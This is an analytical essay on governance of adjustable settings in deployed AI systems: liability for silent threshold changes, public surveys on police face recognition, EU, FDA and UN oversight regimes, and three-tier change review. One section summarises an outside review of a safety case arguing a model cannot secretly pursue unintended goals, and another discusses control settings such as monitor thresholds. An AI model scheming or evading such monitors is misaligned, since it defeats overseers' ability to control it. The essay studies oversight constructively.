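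The prisoner's dilemma justifies banning the self-protecting setting, but not making a single setting compulsory. Under such a ban, no driver who chose the impartial setting would face a risk above 4, and anyone willing to accept more risk for the sake of others could still have an altruistic car. The same reasoning supports a minimum following distance that drivers may lengthen but not shorten.

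### Responsibility for a value the deployer can't see

Whoever chooses a setting, someone else may take the blame for it. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, a study from the University of York, distinguish four meanings of "responsible":

- **Role responsibility** means having a task or duty.
- **Causal responsibility** means having contributed to the outcome.
- **Legal liability** means having to pay compensation, obey a court order or face punishment.
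- **Moral responsibility** means deserving blame or praise.

These can fall on different parties. Ryan and colleagues apply them to a tool they are developing for patients with type 2 diabetes. It labels a patient's risk of a complication, such as a heart attack within six months, as "High" or "Low". The doctor sees the label and a list of the features that influenced it most, such as body mass index.

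Suppose a clinic buys a similar tool, and the developer later raises the cut-off between the labels from 10% to 20% without telling anyone. A patient with a 15% risk is now labelled "Low" instead of "High". The doctor postpones treatment, and the patient has a heart attack. The list of features is the same under either cut-off, so nothing on the screen reveals the change.

| | Developer | Clinic | Doctor |
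|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Choose and test the cut-off | Check the tool before and during use | Decide on treatment |
| Causal | Yes, through the new cut-off | Perhaps, if a local check would have caught it | Yes, through the decision |
| Legal | Possible, but harder to establish | May have to pay for its doctor's mistake | May face a negligence claim |
| Moral | To blame for changing it silently | To blame only if it could have found out | Little or none |

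The clinic can be liable here for a cut-off it didn't choose and couldn't inspect. Ryan and colleagues note that the law can hold one party responsible for another's act even if the first contributed nothing to the harm. The clinic could defend itself by showing that it followed good practice, but people disagree widely on what good practice is for machine learning. It might still win, or recover any damages it paid from the developer under their contract. A clinic that wants to rely on the contract should make sure the contract requires notice of every change to the cut-off.

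Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for an operator who takes the blame for outputs they didn't create and may not understand. Their own analysis of the diabetes tool shows how this can happen. They listed possible faults, such as gaps in the training data, and proposed a remedy for each. Many of the remedies relied on the doctor to talk to the patient, use the tool's explanations and put clinical expertise first. Each of these is sensible, but together they could lengthen consultations and increase the risk the doctor bears.

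The legal consequences of the Tempe crash also fell more heavily on the operator than on Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil claim, so no court tested its liability for deactivating the Volvo's automatic braking. The operator failed at her task, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but the software's late warning had made that task harder.

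To prevent such outcomes, the York team maps every actor and task, then checks whether each task could be missing, late, duplicated, badly done, given to the wrong person or given to someone with too much to do. In the cut-off example, this would show that nobody had the task of telling clinics about changes. Experts have reviewed the method, but no accident has yet tested its predictions. The Tempe map also leaves out the woman who was killed, because she had no task in the system. That is reasonable in a map of jobs, but a committee that used only the map would overlook the people exposed to the risk.

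### What surveys have asked the public

British surveys on police facial recognition are among the best evidence of what people want, though their questions are mostly about use of the technology rather than its settings. *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports a January 2025 Home Office survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales, randomly sampled from a standing panel. Asked about police use of the technology overall, 64% supported it and 11% opposed it.

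Support was 81% among people who trusted the police completely and 30% among those who didn't trust them at all. Only a quarter of respondents had heard "a lot" or "a fair amount" about police use. The survey took place almost a year before the public learned that the national database's software made more false matches for some groups.

The ICO commissioned an online survey of 3,216 adults across the UK in February 2025. Its questions come closer to the issue of who should decide:

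| Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|
| Should all UK police forces follow the same rules on facial recognition? | 91% yes |
| Do they do so now? | 42% yes |
| An officer should review matches manually | 81% agreed |
| Three most important things for regulation | 53% included accuracy, 35% police training, 33% lack of bias |
| Police use is currently regulated to an appropriate level | 48% agreed, 38% neutral |

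None of these questions covers who should choose the match threshold. The 91% figure suggests little support for letting each force set its own rules, but a national rule could fix a maximum error rate and still let each force choose its threshold. A demand for accuracy does not favour a particular threshold either, because it does not specify which kind of error matters more.

Survey answers also depend heavily on wording. In the ICO survey, 70% agreed that police should tell people when and where they use live facial recognition. When told in another question that openness might make the technology less effective, 61% preferred effectiveness. 49% told the ICO that the technology may work less well for some demographic groups, but only 20% of the Home Office's respondents picked possible bias from a list of concerns. An official could mislead people by quoting only one of these figures,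 even accurately.

Other surveys suggest that people want rules but know little about the existing ones. Biometric Update's *Brits support police use of biometrics technology but only if it's regulated* reports that in a 2024 Alan Turing Institute survey, 53% thought the benefits of biometrics outweighed the concerns, while a majority wanted every use either explicitly regulated or banned. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, based on a June 2025 survey of over 2,000 adults, found significant gaps in awareness of how little regulation there was. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Public attitudes report 2025* acknowledges that its survey recorded whether people said they understood why police collect biometric data but couldn't test whether they did.

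Surveys are good but partial evidence of whether an arrangement is legitimate. They can show whether people accept it, whom they trust to run it and whether some groups object more than others. But majority opinion alone can't settle the question when the harm falls mainly on a minority. In the Home Office survey, Black respondents were significantly more likely than others to oppose police use of facial recognition, and Black women had by far the highest false-match rate in laboratory tests.

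A survey cannot show that a threshold is safe, because public approval of a similarity score of 0.80 would not change how many false matches the software makes at that score. Public opinion is more relevant to how false matches should be weighed against missed ones when the threshold is set. Researchers could tell respondents that a lower setting produces about 20 more wrong candidates for each additional right one, describe what happens to people who are wrongly matched, and ask whether the trade is worth making. The answers would be more useful to whoever sets the threshold than a measure of general support for the technology.

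### Separating setting from watching

Everyone who might choose a setting knows something the others don't and has some reason to choose badly. This suggests that whoever is allowed to change a setting should not be the only one monitoring its effects.

The argument applies even to a team acting in good faith. If the team sets a threshold based on a mistaken belief about the system, it is likely to make the same mistake when it interprets the monitoring data. It may also have a stake in the result, as police forces did when they judged the face-match threshold by the number of leads it gave them. A watcher with different beliefs and interests is more likely to notice a problem. If the team catches 60% of harmful changes and an independent watcher catches 60% of the rest, together they catch 84%. A watcher who sees only the team's own summaries adds much less.

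Older work on organisations supports the same view. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. Ryan and colleagues report that he proposed adding bodies with oversight duties and giving conflicting responsibilities to different bodies. Manheim and Homewood cite research finding that a company's board can't control, monitor and oversee the company at once. US nuclear operators already work under a version of the principle. They may make many changes alone but must record their reasons and report to the regulator.

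The most obvious difficulty with adding a second team is the expertise it needs. Manheim and Homewood point out that oversight means little unless the overseer understands the system's inputs, outputs and parts, and how it responds to change. A hospital with 60 sepsis cases a year can't afford a second team with that expertise, so it would have to share one with other hospitals, which would give more people access to patient records. For a chatbot's safety classifier, each extra person who knows the threshold could leak it to attackers.

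If the developer and the hospital both monitor sensitivity, each may also become less careful, assuming that the other will raise the alarm. The York method treats duplicated tasks as a possible fault for this reason. The developer and the hospital need to agree in writing who checks which figure and how often.

The principle causes less delay than it might seem to, because it requires a second party to monitor the setting but not to approve changes. Michigan could still have paused its sepsis alerts as quickly as it did, as long as it told the second party. For a few settings, such as the cut-off on a drug pump, the possible harm is grave enough to justify waiting for approval as well. For many minor settings, even monitoring by a second party would take more effort than it was worth.

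An organization can easily call its monitors independent when they are not. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory's quality inspectors, whom management can describe as part of the production line or as a separate check on it without changing anything about their work. Better signs of independence are who pays the monitors, who can dismiss them and whether they receive the raw records.

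Watchers have biases too. One who is blamed for misses but never for false alarms will press for ever lower thresholds, so watchers should have to report both kinds of error. Watchers also need some power to act, or at least access to someone who has it. A watcher who can choose new values becomes another setter, whom somebody else must watch. The power to stop the system or demand a review raises a milder form of the same problem, because a stop can also do harm. But needless stops hurt the deployer, who will therefore have good reason to count them.

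## What laws and safety-case reviews let oversight bodies require

An outside oversight body can do little unless a law obliges the developer or deployer to respond to it. Six powers matter for overseeing a setting: seeing its value, learning the reasons for it, approving changes, requiring someone to monitor its effects, receiving reports of harm, and stopping the system. The EU's AI Act, the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices, and a new United Nations regulation on automated driving each grant some of these powers. The three differ most in how they treat changes to settings.

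### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classes some uses of AI as "high-risk", including remote face recognition and the triage of emergency patients. The duties for these uses were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the first set to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, so no authority can enforce either yet.

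Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must test it before selling it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the developer set beforehand. The developer must also document its main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and tell deployers how accurate the system is. Authorities can demand the documentation. But the Act doesn't set values for the thresholds, and for most of the uses it lists, the developer assesses its own compliance.

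A change requires a new assessment only if it is a "substantial modification", meaning one that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. A deployer that makes such a modification takes on the developer's legal duties. But if the developer of face-matching software states in its documentation that police may choose any threshold from 0.70 to 0.90, a force could lower its threshold from 0.85 to 0.75 without a new assessment or any duty to report the change. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the British police database software, that change raised the rate of false matches from 0.2% to 13.1%. An authority reviewing the documentation should therefore check how wide the permitted range is before it looks at the recommended value.

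Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform both the developer and the authority. They must also report serious incidents, although police need not hand over sensitive operational data. *AI Act Incident Notification* quotes the definition of a serious incident, which covers four kinds of outcome:

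- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Any one of these is enough, even if the system caused it only indirectly. A wrongful arrest after a false match might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights, but lowering the match threshold would not qualify until someone could link it to such an outcome.

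The developer normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, and the authority can order the developer to correct, withdraw or recall the system. Evidence may be gone by then, because deployers have to keep logs for only six months unless another law requires longer. British police chiefs used a higher face-match threshold for a month, and under a six-month rule the logs of that month's searches could have been deleted before the data protection regulator heard about the change.

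### Changes the FDA approves in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application when a change could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A company that often retrains its model would be applying constantly. In December 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without a new application if it follows the plan.

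Under the FDA's guidance, the maker should describe each planned change, including whether it will apply everywhere or only at certain sites. The maker should also set out a protocol covering the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how updates will reach users. It should then assess the benefits and risks of each change on its own and of all the changes together.

For example, the maker of an AI system for breast screening might plan to recalculate its threshold whenever a mammography machine gets new software. The protocol could require images of 400 women with cancer and 10,000 without, all produced with the new software. The maker could release the new threshold only if the AI then flagged at least 90% of the women with cancer and at most 6% of those without. If no threshold met both conditions, the maker would have to improve the model or apply to the FDA.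 In the Scottish study, a software upgrade roughly tripled the AI's recall rate. A test like this would have revealed the problem, provided the AI's maker heard about the upgrade in time.

This arrangement gives the regulator more say over changes than the EU's does, because the FDA approves the method and the pass marks before the maker uses them. It resembles the nuclear "setpoint control program". But makers don't have to submit a plan, and a plan binds only the maker. A hospital that picks an alert threshold within the range on the label generally doesn't need anyone's permission.

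### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two closely related texts on automated driving. One is a UN Regulation, for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country that has signed the underlying agreement is expected to start adopting all or part of the Global Technical Regulation into its own law, or to explain in writing why it can't.

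The new UN Regulation on driverless vehicles, provisionally No. 185, can take effect no earlier than the end of January 2027. According to the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted only if no more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of 30 July 2026. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month.

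Under the draft UN regulation on automated driving systems, manufacturers must submit a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must also describe the roads, weather and speeds it can handle, and run a safety management system with regular internal and external audits. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or extra tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that authorities audit the manufacturer's choice of driving scenarios to check that it covers the reasonably foreseeable ones.

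After launch, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report "critical and significant occurrences" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Collisions count as critical, according to *ADS*, a summary on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs. Each vehicle must also record safety data in a standard format, so investigators would not depend on a company's own recordings the way the NTSB did in Tempe.

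The rules are less clear on changes. A drafting document that GlobalAutoRegs summarises treats a retrained model as a new version, which needs new validation, reassessment and a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156. Software identifiers help an authority tell which version a car is running. However, the drafting group listed "system updates and thresholds" as a topic for future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers and authorities may therefore disagree about which changes to a setting need approval.

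### Numbers in the law or numbers in the file

| Power | EU AI Act, high-risk uses | FDA, with a change plan | UN rules on automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the value | Authority can demand the documentation | Maker submits the plan and its pass marks | Authority reviews the safety case |
| Hear the reasons | Developer records main choices and assumptions | Maker justifies each planned change | Maker argues that no unreasonable risk remains |
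| Approve changes | New assessment for substantial, unplanned changes | FDA approves the method and limits in advance | Reassessment of new versions; thresholds left for later work |
| Require monitoring | Developer and deployer | Maker, as set out in the plan | Maker, under audit |
| Receive reports | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, usually within 30 days | Critical and significant occurrences |
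| Stop the system | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Recall or withdrawal of approval | Withdrawal of the vehicle type's approval |

None of these regimes sets the score that should trigger an alarm or the distance an automated car should keep from the car ahead. Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the UN draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and reporting than on pass-or-fail tests.

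Other vehicle rules do specify parameters. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping, requires a gap of at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, at 60 km/h. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, specifies parameters for traffic scenarios. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that China told the UN group its national rules build on the UN text with more detailed provisions.

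There is a good case for leaving the numbers out. Face-match scores, for example, aren't comparable between products. A fixed number can also be wrong for a particular product and still let the maker say it complied. Mobileye's safe-distance formula, with the example values used earlier, gives a worst-case gap of about 44 metres for a car at 60 km/h, far more than the 26.7 metres in Regulation No. 157. A rule about outcomes can also cover a bad setting that nobody thought to list. The UN draft requires a car that can't avoid a collision to "aim to mitigate its severity". Uber's test car in Tempe was set not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, so it would have failed that requirement, even though no regulator knew about the setting.

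The same rule would not have set a limit on how long Uber's pause before braking could last. An inspector can check a number in minutes, but judging whether a risk is "unreasonable" takes expertise and time. As with IEEE 2846, two manufacturers can also satisfy the same wording with very different numbers. The best compromise is a law that sets the outcome and requires each manufacturer to write its own numbers into the approved file. Those numbers would bind the manufacturer until it changed them through an agreed procedure. Thresholds could differ between products, but inspectors would still have something definite to check.

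### An outside review of a safety case

Outcome-based rules depend heavily on how well outsiders can review a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the debate about how to write safety cases for the most capable AI models is still new. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few detailed outside reviews. It examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

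DeepMind argued that to do this, a model would need to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans and understand its own situation well enough to exploit it. It used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, but found that the argument left out much of what a safety case in an older industry would contain.

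DeepMind did not specify in its safety case whether the "model" included its tools, memory, surrounding software and guardrails. It limited its claim to "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. An authority could not have told from the safety case whether the claim would still apply if the model were given internet access.

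The document set no numerical target for reducing risk and did not define "severe harm". The reviewers had to supply their own definition: roughly $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. Without a target, nobody can say how strong the evidence needs to be or how many incidents a monitor can be allowed to miss.

DeepMind extended its conclusion to "immediate successors" within four months, but did not tie that limit to anything measurable. The reviewers wanted explicit triggers for reassessment, a way to update the argument with operational data, and a statement of which versions, uses and abilities it holds for. A limit based on abilities would have helped the UK AI Security Institute, which kept open internet access in its tests as the models became more capable.

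The reviewers also looked for counter-examples to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, an error in a software release made the broker Knight Capital send more than four million orders into the stock market in 45 minutes, which cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, nobody was hiding anything, and a single change reached a critical system because ordinary checks failed. The SEC already required brokers to control the limits on orders, and it later charged Knight with violating that rule, so having the right rule is not enough.

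The review has limits. Its team set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias, and one member had helped create the method they used. The team could see only what DeepMind had published and could not tell whether the company had used the document to decide on deployment or had written it as research, so some of the missing analysis may exist inside the company. An oversight body without a right to see internal documents would have the same difficulty, which is a reason to give it that right.

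*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a business building on another company's model can't freeze the version it assessed, because the developer may update the model outside the business's control. The paper proposes that government bodies or accredited third parties validate safety cases, and that a registry store each validated version. An inspector could then compare a threshold recorded in the registry with the one the deployed system uses.

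### Putting the system on trial

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes ways for regulators to use safety cases. It distinguishes between arguments that a model can't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting and arguments that it can't do so given the developer's controls. The settings matter more for the second kind. If a model is too weak to attack a computer network, its safety doesn't depend on whether the network filter is on. Once it is capable enough, the safety case has to specify the filter, the monitor's threshold and the rule for stopping a run, and changing any of them can invalidate the argument.

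Their most distinctive proposal is a "risk case", in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous. The regulator would read it alongside the developer's safety case and question both sides before deciding. This addresses a known weakness of safety cases, whose reviewers tend to examine the dangers the developer lists and overlook those it leaves out. To make the process fair, regulators could fund the opposing experts. For a critical threshold, regulators could ask these experts to find the patients, roads or attacks for which the proposed value works worst.

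Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to monitor systems continuously, and regulators to revoke a certificate immediately if evidence invalidates the safety case. They recommend that regulators publish guidelines on how they will judge evidence, turn these into firm standards where they can, and tolerate less risk for worse outcomes. Their example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe during one deployment period is 0.1%. The total risk grows with the number of developers and periods. If ten developers each had four such periods a year at that limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 4%, assuming independent risks. A regulator should therefore set a limit for the whole industry and derive each developer's share from it.

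In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training continues. Clymer and colleagues focus on deployment, including use inside the company, but think their framework could also apply to decisions about training. A safety case at that stage is harder to write because the finished model hasn't been tested. It would have to rely mostly on settings such as network access, isolation and the conditions for stopping a run, and these settings failed in that summer's cyber tests. A company's support for safety cases doesn't give any outsider the power to reject the one it writes.

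### A one-page specification for live face matching

The illustrative table below applies the format of a reactor's technical specifications to a police force's live face-matching system. It is not an official proposal. The threshold of 0.64 and the false-alert rate of 0.1% come from the Home Office's guidance for Immigration Enforcement, and the other numbers are invented. The last column covers the law that applies to police in England and Wales.

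| Item | Illustrative requirement | Does current law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | At most 10 false alerts in each block of 10,000 faces (0.1%) | No |
| Protective settings | The software will not run below 0.64; scanning pauses at the fifth false alert in a block | No |
| Conditions for operation | Tested software version; watchlist no larger than the one tested; two trained officers compare the faces before anyone stops a person; logging works | Only in part: data protection law requires some logs |
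| Surveillance test before each deployment | Staff read the threshold from the running software and check that stored pairs of pictures still get the same scores | No |
| Monthly surveillance test | Volunteers on the watchlist walk past the cameras 50 times; staff investigate if there are fewer than 40 alerts | No |
| Test of each new version | An independent laboratory reports misses and false alerts by age, sex and ethnicity | Only in part: equality law requires reasonable steps to check for bias |
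| Who may change a value | The force proposes, the oversight body approves, and a named officer makes the change | No |
| Notice within one working day | Any pause, failed test or arrest after a false alert | No |
| Stop | More than 10 false alerts in a block, an untested version or a failed log; after a breach of the safety limit, the oversight body must agree to a restart | No |

The limit on false alerts needs a defined unit. Biometric Update reports the Home Office figure as fewer than one false alert per 1,000 "comparisons". If a comparison meant checking one face against one photograph, a watchlist of 2,000 people could produce almost two false alerts for every passer-by. The specification therefore sets the limit per face scanned. The watchlist also needs a maximum size, because a longer list produces more false alerts at the same threshold.

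Scanning pauses at five false alerts to leave a margin below the limit. If both alerts in Immigration Enforcement's Holyhead trial were false, the normal rate would be about two per 10,000 faces, and chance alone would cause a pause in about 5% of blocks. If the true rate rose to the limit, scanning would pause in about 97% of blocks, compared with only about 54% if the pause came at ten false alerts. After a pause, a senior officer who isn't running the deployment could look for a cause and restart scanning, perhaps within half an hour.

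The number of false alerts doesn't show how many suspects the system misses. Immigration Enforcement automatically deletes the images of people who don't trigger an alert. This protects passers-by but leaves no record of missed suspects, so the specification uses volunteers. If the system recognises them 90% of the time, a test of 50 walks has about a 1% chance of producing fewer than 40 alerts. If recognition has fallen to 70%, the chance is about 92%. Fifty walks are too few to compare ethnic groups, so forces would need to pool their results.

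Most of the table has no basis in current law. The Home Office's two figures are guidance, which it can rewrite. The check by two officers resembles a requirement in the EU's AI Act, which will make two competent people verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. But the Act doesn't govern British police, and it lets national law exempt police and immigration authorities where the requirement would be disproportionate. The planned British regulator could adopt a table like this in its code of practice.

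### Approve, notify or log

It would be better to sort changes to AI systems into three tiers, based on how much harm a wrong value could do before someone reversed it, because requiring approval for every change in every system would be unworkable. An oversight body would review settings that expose the public to serious risk, and an independent safety committee would review most hospital settings.

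| Tier | What happens | Face matching | Sepsis alarm | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | The reviewer agrees before the change | Going below 0.64 | Switching off the input check | Turning off safety classifiers for a group of customers |
| Notify | The change takes effect at once, and the reviewer hears within a day | Raising the threshold to 0.66 | New threshold from an approved formula after retraining | New classifier threshold within approved error limits |
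| Log | The team records the change and the reason, and the reviewer checks a sample | Layout of the officer's screen | Number of reasons displayed | Wording of a refusal message |

The main practical objection to requiring approval is that people may be hurt while a reviewer deliberates. Under these tiers, anyone responsible for the system could immediately pause it or restore the last approved value, then notify the reviewer. The reviewer could also approve a method in advance, as the FDA does, so that routine retraining would require only notice.

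A force that needs permission to lower its threshold may hesitate to raise it. To avoid this, the reviewer could let forces try a higher value for up to 30 days and then return to the approved one, provided they report the results. Under this rule, British police chiefs could still have reversed their higher threshold after a month, but the regulator would have heard about both changes within a day and could have asked how many real suspects the higher setting had missed.

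The DeepMind review took six people about four person-months in total for a single round. Reviewing six model releases a year at that rate would occupy two people full-time. A national regulator could staff that for a few leading developers but not for thousands of hospitals. The tiers greatly reduce the work. Suppose a deployer makes 200 changes a year, of which four need approval, 26 need notice and 170 go in the log. If an approval takes three days, a notice an hour and a spot check of a log entry 15 minutes, and the reviewer checks a tenth of the log, the total is about 16 working days, compared with 600 if all 200 changes needed approval.

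Regulators also respond to complaints about paperwork. NHTSA has simplified its crash reporting for automated driving to reduce the burden and focus on safety-critical information. In 2026 it asked for approval to keep collecting the simplified reports. Cutting routine reports is sensible if the remaining ones still show how often a setting takes effect, but crash reports alone don't show that.

Publishing the exact threshold of a chatbot's safety classifier could help attackers, and a company may have legitimate trade secrets. But the oversight body can see such values without publishing them, and the public could still learn the measured error rates and the date of each change. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers disclose that confidential evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and where possible show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access. The case for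 secrecy is weak for police face matching, since several forces already publish their thresholds.

A deployer could avoid approval by dividing a large change into small ones, for example by lowering a threshold from 0.64 to 0.60 in steps of 0.01 and calling each step minor. The rule should therefore compare each new value with the last approved one rather than the current one. A deployer could also get the same effect by enlarging the watchlist instead, so the approval tier should depend on how a change affects the error rates.

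A deployer could most easily evade review by recording an important change as a trivial one. If five of the 170 log entries belonged in a higher tier, a random check of 17 would find at least one of them about 41% of the time. If the deployer did the same every year for three years, the reviewer would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one misfiled change. The penalty for misfiling would have to be considerably worse for the deployer than the delay it avoided, and after finding one misfiled change, the reviewer should read the whole log.
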